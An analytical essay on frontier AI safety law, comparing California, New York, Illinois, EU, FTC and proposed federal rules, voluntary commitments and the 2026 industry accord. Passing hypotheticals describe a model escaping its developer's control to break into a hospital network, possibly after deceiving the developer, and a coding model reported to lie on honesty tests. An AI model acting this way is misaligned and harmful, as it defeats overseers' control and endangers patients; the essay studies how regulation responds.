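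New York and Illinois also prohibit large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement. This resembles licensing, but the statement covers only the developer's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, not safety. In Illinois, a developer that doesn't file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company of the size the law covers.

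### What lawmakers dropped on the way

No state has revived the shutdown requirement from S.B. 1047. CSIS attributes this partly to pressure from companies and other interested groups. New York also dropped a clause that would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models in the state. That was arguably the greater loss, because a deployment ban could prevent harm that a shutdown can only limit once it has begun.

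Without such a clause, a state can't require a company to keep a dangerous model off the market unless the company's own framework contains that promise. CSIS gives the example of Mythos, which Anthropic first released only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. No authority could have required Anthropic to limit the release, and another company might have decided differently.

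California's legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to S.B. 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also included it, but it met fierce opposition and the final version leaves it out. It also drops the whistleblower protections, which CSIS considers a cheap and effective safeguard, and cuts the maximum fines by 90%. The original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

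New York's legislators kept some provisions that are stronger than California's. The deadline for reporting incidents is a fifth as long, and companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. The amended act also gives rule-making powers to the state's Department of Financial Services, which will have a special office for AI. The department could use these powers to specify how much detail is enough, which would make it harder for companies to comply with a vague framework.

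CSIS suggests that S.B. 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved quickly towards the mildest law once it existed. New York fits this pattern, but Illinois fits it less well, because its legislators started from the same text and made it stricter. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require independent safety audits.

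The Illinois auditor examines whether a company has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. An outside evaluator instead tests what a model can do, or how easily a user can get past its safeguards. The auditor could therefore approve a company that never let an outsider test its models, provided that its framework didn't promise such testing.

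### An incident at a hospital

The reporting rules differ more in practice than their deadlines suggest, because each law defines an incident differently. Suppose that in March 2027 a developer loses control of a model, which then breaks into a hospital's computer network. The developer is subject to S.B. 53 and has signed the EU code.

| Date | What the developer learns | Report due under S.B. 53 | Report due under the EU code |
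| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | The model has broken into the network, but nobody is hurt | Probably none | 6 March, for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 3 March | The attack has permanently disabled the hospital's systems | Probably none | 5 March, for disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 6 March | A patient has died as a result | 21 March, or 7 March if the incident still threatens life | 16 March, for a death |

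European officials would hear about the attack by 5 March, before the patient's death was discovered. California officials might not hear until 21 March. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident in California only once it has caused death or bodily injury, so the 15-day reporting period wouldn't begin until 6 March. New York and Illinois use the same definition, but their deadline is 72 hours, so the report would be due by 9 March.

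California's 24-hour rule is less helpful than it appears, because an event that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also meet the definition of a "critical safety incident". On 3 March the developer might realise that patients were in danger and still have no duty under S.B. 53 to warn anyone. The duty could begin earlier if the model had also deceived the developer to escape its controls.

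A responsible developer would call the hospital and the police at once, and other laws might require it to. The European approach also has a drawback, since officials would receive three reports about one attack within about two weeks, and the first might be wrong or incomplete. But they could act on the first report while there was still time to prevent the death, which is a good reason to accept some poor reports.

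### What happens when a company lowers its own standard

A company can loosen its framework and still comply with all three state laws. If the change is material, the company has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve either. A company that weakened its policy on 1 March could apparently release a model under the weaker policy on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. Concealing the change for that long would be hard, though, because the company must publish a report with each new model and must not mislead anyone about its compliance.

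Under this kind of law, heavier fines make companies more likely to keep their promises, but also likely to make fewer of them. Suppose a company expects a strict promise to bring it goodwill worth $300,000, and sees a 40% chance that it will break the promise and pay a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $400,000, so the company is better off not making the promise. If the maximum fine were $200,000, the expected fine would be only $80,000, and the company would make the promise.

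Anthropic's conduct fits this prediction. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents The Midas Project's work, Gallagher recounts that the company supported S.B. 53 but did not use its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with it. Instead, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher finds that this document defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone by changing the voluntary policy, so it could leave the legal one as it was.

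A more charitable reading is that keeping its most ambitious plans out of the legal document lets a company continue to publish them without risking a lawsuit whenever one fails. If every plan were enforceable, companies might publish fewer of them. But the public then needs to know which document is binding, because a reader who finds only the stricter one will overestimate what California can enforce.

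Legal penalties may also distort a company's judgement of its own test results. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that the policy created an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Still, a company that has promised to stop when a test shows danger has a strong interest in the test not showing it, and a fine for not stopping makes that interest stronger.

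Under the state laws, a company can't delete any of the ten topics, and a public justification gives journalists, employees and rivals something to criticise. Whether these limits are enough depends, as it did before the laws, on how much the company cares about criticism.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about five weeks after S.B. 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model the company had classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not followed its own framework, which the group interpreted as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour for a model with this classification.

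OpenAI's own safety report provided some of the evidence. Gallagher points out that OpenAI announced in the introduction that it was activating the safeguards associated with the classification. On page 29, however, the company acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

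OpenAI's interpretation would be a weak safeguard even if the company always intended it. If protection is required only when a model has an ability that the company can't reliably measure, the company may never find that it needs the protection. It would be safer to assume that a model has the ability until a good test shows otherwise. In OpenAI's favour, it disclosed the problem in its own report, and outsiders might otherwise have had little to complain about.

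A court could settle the dispute only if California's attorney general sued, because no one else can sue for S.B. 53's penalties. The attorney general would first have to show that the law covered GPT-5.3-Codex. Estimates CSIS used in May 2026 put only one OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, above the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But the law also counts the computing used for an earlier model that the new one was based on, so the true total might be higher than outsiders think, and OpenAI has the records. The court would then have to decide what the framework required. S.B. 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, so OpenAI would have to persuade the court that its reading was right, not just sincere.

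The Midas Project has found other cases in which compliance depends on what a framework covers. In August 2025, before S.B. 53 took effect, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models.

Google's case came in February 2026. Its framework promised new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. An updated version of its Deep Think system scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but Google at first said that the evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro applied. It later added that it had run further tests and found the system safe to launch. A week afterwards, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document, which led The Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had already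 been running on the new model.

These accounts come from a critic, and the companies may have had better reasons than the ones they gave. But each company was the first to interpret its own promise. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring companies to define precisely the conditions that trigger their commitments, or by assuming that a framework covers every frontier model it doesn't clearly exclude.

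### Illinois's auditors and California's new law

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

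An annual audit could have found the gap between OpenAI's framework and its safeguards, but perhaps not until months after the model's release. It also wouldn't fix a framework that promises too little. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would easily pass an audit against its compliance framework, because the company wrote the framework to be easy to meet.

California enacted a milder law on auditing, S.B. 813, in September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for recognising independent verification organisations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider their technical skill, methods and independence from the companies they assess. It must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Newsom signed the bill on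 9 September, together with A.B. 1405, which according to CIO Dive creates a state registry of AI auditors.

S.B. 813 explicitly states that no company has to use one of these organisations. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also describes the scheme as voluntary in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The release calls the law the first of its kind in the nation, though CSIS had already reported that Virginia and Connecticut had enacted a similar model.

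The law does give companies a small incentive to get audited. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, the court can treat an audit that met a recognised standard as relevant evidence, but not as conclusive. S.B. 813 could matter more alongside the Illinois law, which requires competent auditors but sets up no system for identifying them. A California designation would be a convenient way for an auditor to show its competence.

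### When a broken promise is already illegal

The FTC can act on a broken public promise without an AI statute because the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices in general. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the agency has to show that a company made a claim, or left something out, that was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably. The claim or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect customers' decisions about the product. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

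Suppose a developer advertises to banks that outside experts test every model before release, then sells them one that no outsider has tested. The FTC would have a strong case, since the claim is specific and false, and a bank might well choose a supplier because of it. The case would be weaker if the promise appeared only on page 30 of a safety framework. The company could argue that no customer read it, or that customers choose a chatbot for its price and quality, not its policy on biological weapons.

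A company that sincerely announces a plan and later drops it openly has probably deceived nobody. But if the company stops following the plan and leaves the promise on its website, customers can reasonably believe that the promise still holds. Vague wording protects a company here, as it does under S.B. 53, because the FTC would struggle to prove that a promise to "consider" something was false.

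In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, the FTC could have argued that the safety report's introduction was misleading. OpenAI could have replied that it explained the problem in the same document. That reply has some merit, but a detail on page 29 doesn't necessarily correct the impression left by the introduction.

S.B. 53 makes one part of such a case easier because a statement doesn't have to influence customers to violate it. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about a large developer's compliance with its framework, so a lie told to reporters or legislators could be enough.

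The FTC usually responds to a first deception with an order that forbids the company to repeat it, and can seek large fines if the company then violates the order. Facebook, for example, settled a case about its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. An AI company that broke a safety promise for the first time might face little immediate penalty, but it would risk a large fine if it did so again under an order.

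### The European Commission's powers

The EU can do more than California when a company weakens its own safety policy. The AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk frontier model to assess and reduce the model's most serious risks, whatever the developer's own framework says. If a company weakened its framework and then followed the weaker version, California's attorney general could not pursue it for breaching the framework, but the European Commission could still argue that it had failed to reduce a risk.

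The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model's availability in the EU or require the developer to withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

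To use these powers, officials must show that a safeguard was inadequate, which is harder than showing that a company broke a written promise. The act's duties are broad, and the code also leaves room for judgement. CSIS notes that signatories can avoid outside evaluation if a model is similar to one already considered safe, or if they can't find suitable experts. A company could spend years arguing that its model was similar enough. The proceedings that the Commission was preparing against OpenAI and Anthropic in December may be the first serious test of how it handles such arguments.

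## Do voluntary commitments delay binding rules?

California's legislators took the idea of a published safety framework from companies that already had one. The voluntary practice seems to have helped lead to a law by showing that such a requirement was workable. But a voluntary commitment can also prevent a law by persuading people that they no longer need one. Events in Washington on 29 September 2026 could fit either account. President Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord that anticipates possible legislation, and on the same day a senator blocked a bill that would have required access to new models 45 days before their release.

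### Why people might settle for less than a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain how an industry can forestall a law by regulating itself. People who want the law have to learn about the problem, find others who agree, settle on a strategy, and then compete with the industry's lobbyists. This takes time and money, so they may accept a voluntary offer that gives them somewhat less than the law would.

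Suppose a law would be worth 60 to the public, but campaigning for it would cost 25. If the industry voluntarily adopts safeguards worth 36, a law would add only 24, less than the cost of campaigning, so the public doesn't campaign. It ends up with 36, instead of the 35 it would have netted by campaigning for the law. The industry gains too, because it does less than the law would have required and saves the cost of lobbying.

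The industry's offer depends on how much a campaign costs. If a campaign cost 5, the industry would have to offer at least 55, and it might prefer to fight the law instead. If a campaign cost more than 60, nobody would start one, and the industry would not need to offer anything. Each company would also rather let its rivals pay for the safeguards that prevent the law. Maxwell and colleagues therefore find that companies forestall laws more often when they can coordinate, and suggest that competition law should let them agree on limits to pollution.

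In this example, the public does well only compared with the law it could realistically win. The model predicts that such a law will be too weak, because a few companies lobby hard while millions of consumers each leave the campaigning to others. Voluntary safeguards may be even weaker than that law.

The model also assumes that the industry can't go back on its safeguards and that the public can see them. Suppose the public believes it is getting 36 but is really getting 10. It still doesn't campaign, because it thinks a law would add only 24. The law would actually add 50, so after paying for the campaign, the public would have 35 instead of 10.

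If the public knows it might be misled, it must be very confident that the industry is keeping its word before accepting a minimal offer. Suppose the industry is delivering either 36 or 10. The public should campaign for a law unless it is at least 96% sure that the figure is 36. At 96%, the expected gain from a law is 0.96 × 24 + 0.04 × 50, or about 25, which equals the cost of the campaign. If the industry offers 50 instead of 36, the public needs to be only about 63% sure that it is delivering 50, so an industry can make up for weak verification by offering more.

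AI companies' promises differ greatly from what the model assumes. Outsiders could confirm only about half of what companies had promised the White House in 2023. Companies can also withdraw their promises, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause even if other companies didn't. If people have stopped paying attention by the time a company withdraws a promise, they have to organise a campaign again.

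Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory on 17 toxic chemicals whose release was unregulated at the time. US emissions of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Factories released less per dollar of goods in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, even after the researchers allowed for the possibility that pollution affects membership. This is reasonable evidence that companies restrain themselves when a law seems more likely. It doesn't show that their restraint prevented a law, which is the more important half of the forestalling hypothesis.

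The emissions figures came from the Toxic Release Inventory, the compulsory reports that King and Lenox also used. Maxwell and colleagues think publishing the figures made campaigns cheaper and so led companies to do more voluntarily. If they are right, a modest disclosure law can strengthen self-regulation. The state AI laws could have a similar effect if the reports they require are informative enough for campaigners to use.

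The model also predicts that once a company has made the cheap improvements, it will lobby harder against rules that require more, because each further improvement costs more. This can be true even if voluntary practice also prepares the way for law. A company that already publishes a safety framework loses little from a law that requires one, and may welcome it because its rivals will have to publish one too. The same company may resist a law that lets officials block its AI models. Voluntary commitments could therefore make it easier to pass a mild law but harder to pass a strict one.

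Self-regulation may cause delays even when it is worthwhile. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models how companies, activists and a regulator interact over time. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. Such delays matter more for AI than for an industry that changes slowly.

### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

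Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, directly tested whether voluntary action by companies forestalls binding rules. Their experiments covered six environmental issues and examined how three groups that press for environmental rules (voters, activists and government officials) responded when companies adopted voluntary programmes. The conservation group Audubon helped them study activists.

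Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. The result for officials may matter most because they write the rules, so a company that has reassured them doesn't need to reassure everybody else.

These experiments are better evidence than the history of any one law, because they can separate the effect of a voluntary programme from everything else that influences opinion. But survey respondents have usually just read about the programme and heard no criticism of it. In real politics, campaigners reply, journalists look for broken promises, and accidents happen, so the effect on the laws that governments pass could be much smaller.

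Voluntary action might also increase support for a law. A shopper who sees cage-free eggs in every supermarket may conclude that a ban on cages would cost little. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) examined in two studies how corporate practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry affect public support for making them compulsory. Lower support was only one of the hypotheses. The article also notes that replacing a law with self-regulation may save costs, but the benefits depend on companies making a genuine effort rather than "greenwashing".

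None of these studies concerned AI, and people may react differently to AI companies. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks" in a leaked prospectus, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Packaging makers don't usually give such warnings, and a promise from a company that does may be less reassuring. Researchers could test this cheaply by describing the September accord to half of a sample and then asking everyone whether outside audits should be compulsory.

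### What the companies signed on 29 September

The accord, formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is one page long. Sundar Pichai signed it for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The table lists its four layers, as quoted by The Free Press Journal, and what each leaves undecided.

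| Layer | What each company promised | What the accord leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | How strong the controls must be |
| Internal checks | To empower a team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | How soon the company must fix a problem |
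| Outside assessment | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended | Who qualifies as independent, what they test, and whether the public sees the results |
| Board oversight | To have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems | What the committee must do about a serious finding |

The first layer applies during training as well as deployment, so it covers unreleased models, which Executive Order 14409 barely reaches. But it carries no penalties, and no federal agency supervises compliance. The National Law Review identifies the lack of standards for auditors as the accord's main weakness. A company chooses and pays its own auditor and doesn't have to publish the report, so the public may have to rely on the company's account of the result.

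In support of the accord, President Trump argued that further rules would be unnecessary and dangerous. According to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*, he said that the companies had widely agreed on "self-regulation" and that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation "automatically". He also described AI as a race with China in which there is no second place. The day before, House Speaker Mike Johnson similarly warned that the country would lose that race if Congress decided to "hyper-regulate".

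Existing law gives prosecutors some power over AI companies, but the FBI mostly investigates crimes that may already have happened and has no general duty to check whether a company tested a model properly. The argument about China is stronger against rules that slow American companies than against a requirement to hire an auditor, which the six companies had just agreed to do.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord with reservations. It likes the accord's flexibility and that companies can choose auditors without the government having to license them. It also expects that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking such a public promise. Cato's analysts in effect describe the forestalling hypothesis and approve of it, since they hope this combination will calm some of the concerns behind calls for more regulation.

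Cato is concerned that a new developer that never signed could ignore the accord, and that smaller companies had no say in a standard that courts might later apply to them. Cato also notes that the accord doesn't limit the government's powers, so a company that passes its audit can't tell whether officials might still sue it or restrict its models, as they did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. These are good reasons for a statute, which could bind companies that didn't sign and limit what officials can do.

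Before the meeting, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, said it would be "an utter failure" unless it led to real guardrails, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. The accord achieves something by this standard, since outside audits and board oversight are real measures in other industries. But it does very little to help the public tell safeguards worth 36 from safeguards worth 10.

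The participants disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text supports Amodei's description slightly more, because it says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". However, it sets no date or condition for doing so and doesn't commit any company to support a bill.

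Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and two executives of the software company Palantir attended the meeting without signing the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If AI resembles the industries that Malhotra and colleagues studied, their missing signatures should make the accord less effective at reducing demand for a law. But the six signatories include the best-known American developers, and many voters may therefore assume that the whole industry has joined.

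The signatories took about nine weeks to set themselves a deadline of 31 December for forming their internal teams and hiring auditors. It is therefore too early to accuse any signatory of breaking its word about auditors, or to cite the audits as a reason not to legislate. No deadline has been reported for the board committees.

### Did the accord stop the Senate bill?

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate on 29 September to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill would have required 45 days of access, compared with the 30 days in Executive Order 14409.

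Most of the obstacles to legislation existed before anyone signed the accord, so the accord may not have given Cruz a reason to block the bill. The forestalling hypothesis does predict something like that effect, and the White House was presenting self-regulation as the answer on the same day.

Trump had opposed new limits on AI for weeks. On 14 September he called recent efforts to restrict it a "conspiracy", while the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were asking for more oversight, according to The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). So the accord may be a result of his opposition rather than a cause of the Senate's inaction, since a president who doesn't want a law but faces a series of alarming incidents has good reason to ask for a pledge.

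The Senate had blocked another AI bill in the same way two weeks earlier. That bill, from Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, would have required developers to install a "kill switch" in advanced models. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kentucky Republican Rand Paul objected because Congress didn't yet understand the technology well enough, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions. The accord didn't exist then, so it can't explain his objection.

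More ambitious negotiations had stopped too. In mid-September, senators were discussing a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Early on the 29th, hours before the White House lunch, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz's own talks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated that they had no agreement, and that a committee could not take up their bill until after the November election. A senator negotiating one AI bill may well object to a colleague rushing through another.

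Warner's bill had little chance of becoming law that week even without Cruz. The House was in recess until early November, as AFP noted in The Standard's *AI bosses head to White House as safety pressure builds*, so it couldn't have voted on anything the Senate passed. After the lunch, Johnson pledged "steady hands" without legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

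All this makes it unlikely that the accord caused the block, but doesn't rule out some influence. Senators knew the meeting was coming and could have expected a pledge, and Cruz may have found it easier to object on a day when the industry was promising to act responsibly. Unanimous consent is also a very poor measure of Senate opinion, since one objection blocks the request whether the other 99 senators support the bill or oppose it.

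If the accord does delay a law, the effect will probably come later and be harder to see. Voters might worry less, activists might find it harder to raise money, and undecided legislators might wait for the first audits. Researchers could look for legislators who supported compulsory audits before the accord and withdrew their support because of it, but they would need to study more than a single day of Senate business.

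Events in June provide slightly better evidence that a voluntary federal scheme can make a law harder to pass. The day after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Sam Altman of OpenAI visited members of Congress to promote a federal framework that included mandatory model reviews. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that AI companies hoped the order would strengthen their case for a law. But Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, said that before the order "we were willing to talk".

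Her remark suggests that the order made some Democrats less willing to negotiate, not that it convinced them a law was unnecessary. It is only one remark, and Cantwell also pointed out how little time was left before the election. But it points to a kind of delay that the economic model leaves out, since lawmakers in the model respond to pressure and have no rivalry of their own. The model also assumes that companies oppose regulation, whereas OpenAI was lobbying for it, partly to replace a patchwork of state rules.

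### When law followed the promises

Voluntary commitments do not always prevent binding AI rules. Several such rules followed voluntary commitments, including the state laws on safety frameworks and President Biden's reporting order, which came three months after companies made their first commitments to the White House.

But the order of events doesn't show that the promises brought the laws forward, and the events of 29 September don't show that the accord held one back. Biden's administration may have planned binding rules all along and used the promises as a stopgap. Nobody knows whether California would have passed a law sooner, or a stricter one, if companies had published no frameworks. Someone could cite the American toy industry's safety standard, for example, either as a success for voluntary preparation or as a delay of up to 36 years.

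Some companies in other industries have used voluntary measures to try to forestall tougher demands. Maxwell and colleagues quote a 1995 Wall Street Journal report that six large securities firms had tightened their controls on derivatives "in an effort to head off legal restrictions". They also say that Union Carbide, the owner of the plant at Bhopal, used its membership of Responsible Care as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices. These examples do not show how often such attempts succeed.

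There is better evidence on how voluntary commitments affect the content of laws than on whether they delay them. The state laws that passed mostly require companies to publish and follow their own policies, which the leading developers were already doing to some extent. Proposals that went well beyond existing practice failed, such as California's shutdown requirement and New York's ban on deploying high-risk models. We would expect this pattern if voluntary practice makes mild laws easier to pass and strict ones harder. But ordinary lobbying would produce much the same pattern, so commitments may be only part of the cause.

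For the accord, the content of a future law may matter more than its date. Illinois passed its audit law almost three months before the six companies promised to have audits, and the law requires companies to publish some of the results, which the accord doesn't. If Congress wrote the four layers into federal law as they stand and overrode the state laws, the companies' promises would become binding, but companies would have to tell the public less about their audits than Illinois already requires.

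## Who should write the safety rules, and who should check them?

The state laws mostly leave companies to write their own safety policies. Congress could do the same nationally, or it could give more of the writing and checking to others. In 2026, the Trump administration, two members of the House, OpenAI, Anthropic and a coalition of campaign groups each proposed a different way to divide this work.

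### Three kinds of rule

A regulator who wants restaurants to serve safe chicken can tell them how to cook it, limit the bacteria in the finished dish, or require each restaurant to work out where contamination might happen and write a plan to prevent it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, call these technology-based, performance-based and management-based regulation. They studied management-based rules in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and found them most useful where companies differ greatly and regulators struggle to measure results.

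For biological risk, a technology-based rule might make developers remove certain virology papers from their training data. A performance-based rule might forbid releasing any model that makes a novice much more likely to succeed in building a dangerous virus. A management-based rule would make developers explain how they look for this danger and what they do when they find it. California's S.B. 53 is management-based.

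Safety testing is immature, which favours management-based rules. A method prescribed by law might fail on the next generation of models. A limit on results needs a test that officials can trust, and for many dangers nobody has one. Anthropic's biology tests, for example, gave ambiguous results. A management-based rule lets a company improve its tests without waiting for a new law.

The drawback is that the company makes more of the decisions. In a working paper, Coglianese and Lazer (2001) describe this as moving discretion from the regulator to the regulated company. In their 2003 article, they add that people disagree about what "good management" is, and that regulators have to get involved at several stages of a company's work. A developer could write a long plan, hold every meeting it requires and still release a dangerous model. Officials would need nearly as much expertise as the people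 who wrote the plan to notice the problem.

### Penalties that escalate

Regulators also need a way to respond when a company breaks a rule. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with persuasion and move to harsher sanctions only if the company doesn't cooperate. They drew the sanctions as a pyramid. Most cases end at the wide base, with advice or a warning. The next levels are civil fines and then criminal penalties, and the top is the loss of the company's licence. When the company starts to cooperate again, the regulator returns to milder measures.

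The severe penalties at the top make persuasion at the bottom more effective, because both sides know what comes next. The steps between them matter too. If a regulator can only send a letter or close the business, a company may reasonably guess that the regulator won't close it over a missing test. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, several intermediate steps came before the shutdown.

Federal officials have mild and severe ways to influence AI companies, but very little in between. They can ask a company for a favour, or they can use export controls to cut off its customers, as they did to Anthropic in June. No federal AI law lets them fine a company moderately for skipping a test.

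Escalation also assumes that the regulator gets several chances. This is reasonable for late reports and vague frameworks. But if a model helps someone release a virus, a warning letter afterwards can't undo the harm, so for the worst dangers officials need the power to start with some of their strongest measures.

### Voluntary review backed by existing law

The Trump administration relies on voluntary testing, through CAISI's agreements and Executive Order 14409, and on whatever powers other laws provide. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of putting strict requirements on companies.

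This design suits a young science because nobody has to decide now what a good safety test will look like in 2028, and officials can revise the tests with each new model. It can also work very fast, as the June export controls showed.

That speed is also the main problem. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, objects that the government is relying on powers that may be legally questionable, were not designed for frontier AI, and give the affected company no due process. Export controls are a poor fit because they are meant to govern foreigners' access, and a model is equally dangerous if it helps an American build a weapon in Ohio. The voluntary half is fragile too. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, so a president could probably close it or change its mission without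 asking Congress.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House bill from July 2026, is the most detailed bill before Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table. It counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months.

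| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; normally report every three months on the risks of internal use |
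| Very large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough |

Much as in Illinois, the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. A verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, assesses whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. Virginia has told its officials to study whether verifiers would work, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

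The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $10 trillion, an expected harm of $10 billion. If verifiers expect $50 billion of benefits, the model passes, while an equally dangerous model with $5 billion of expected benefits fails. But nobody can estimate such a chance precisely, so two honest verifiers could easily differ by a factor of ten. A verifier that put the chance at one in a hundred would fail both models.

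A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers and set minimum requirements for frameworks, which the state laws barely do. Each applicant would propose its own testing methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the company had ignored its advice. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, supports the bill because competing verifiers can keep improving their methods, whereas a statute would fix one method.

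Competition could also make verifiers less strict, because companies choose their verifier and may prefer one that is quick and easily satisfied. The threat of losing a licence works against this, but mostly after something has gone wrong. The bill doesn't directly oblige a company to carry out the verifier's recommendations. The company has to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The Under Secretary could make some corrections compulsory by regulation.

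In an emergency, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration therefore could not use export controls for that purpose, though it might still use them if it gave a different reason.

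The bill also improves on the state laws' definition of an incident by counting loss of control even if nobody is hurt. In the earlier example of a model that breaks into a hospital's network on 1 March, the developer would have to report by 4 March, two days before the patient's death comes to light.

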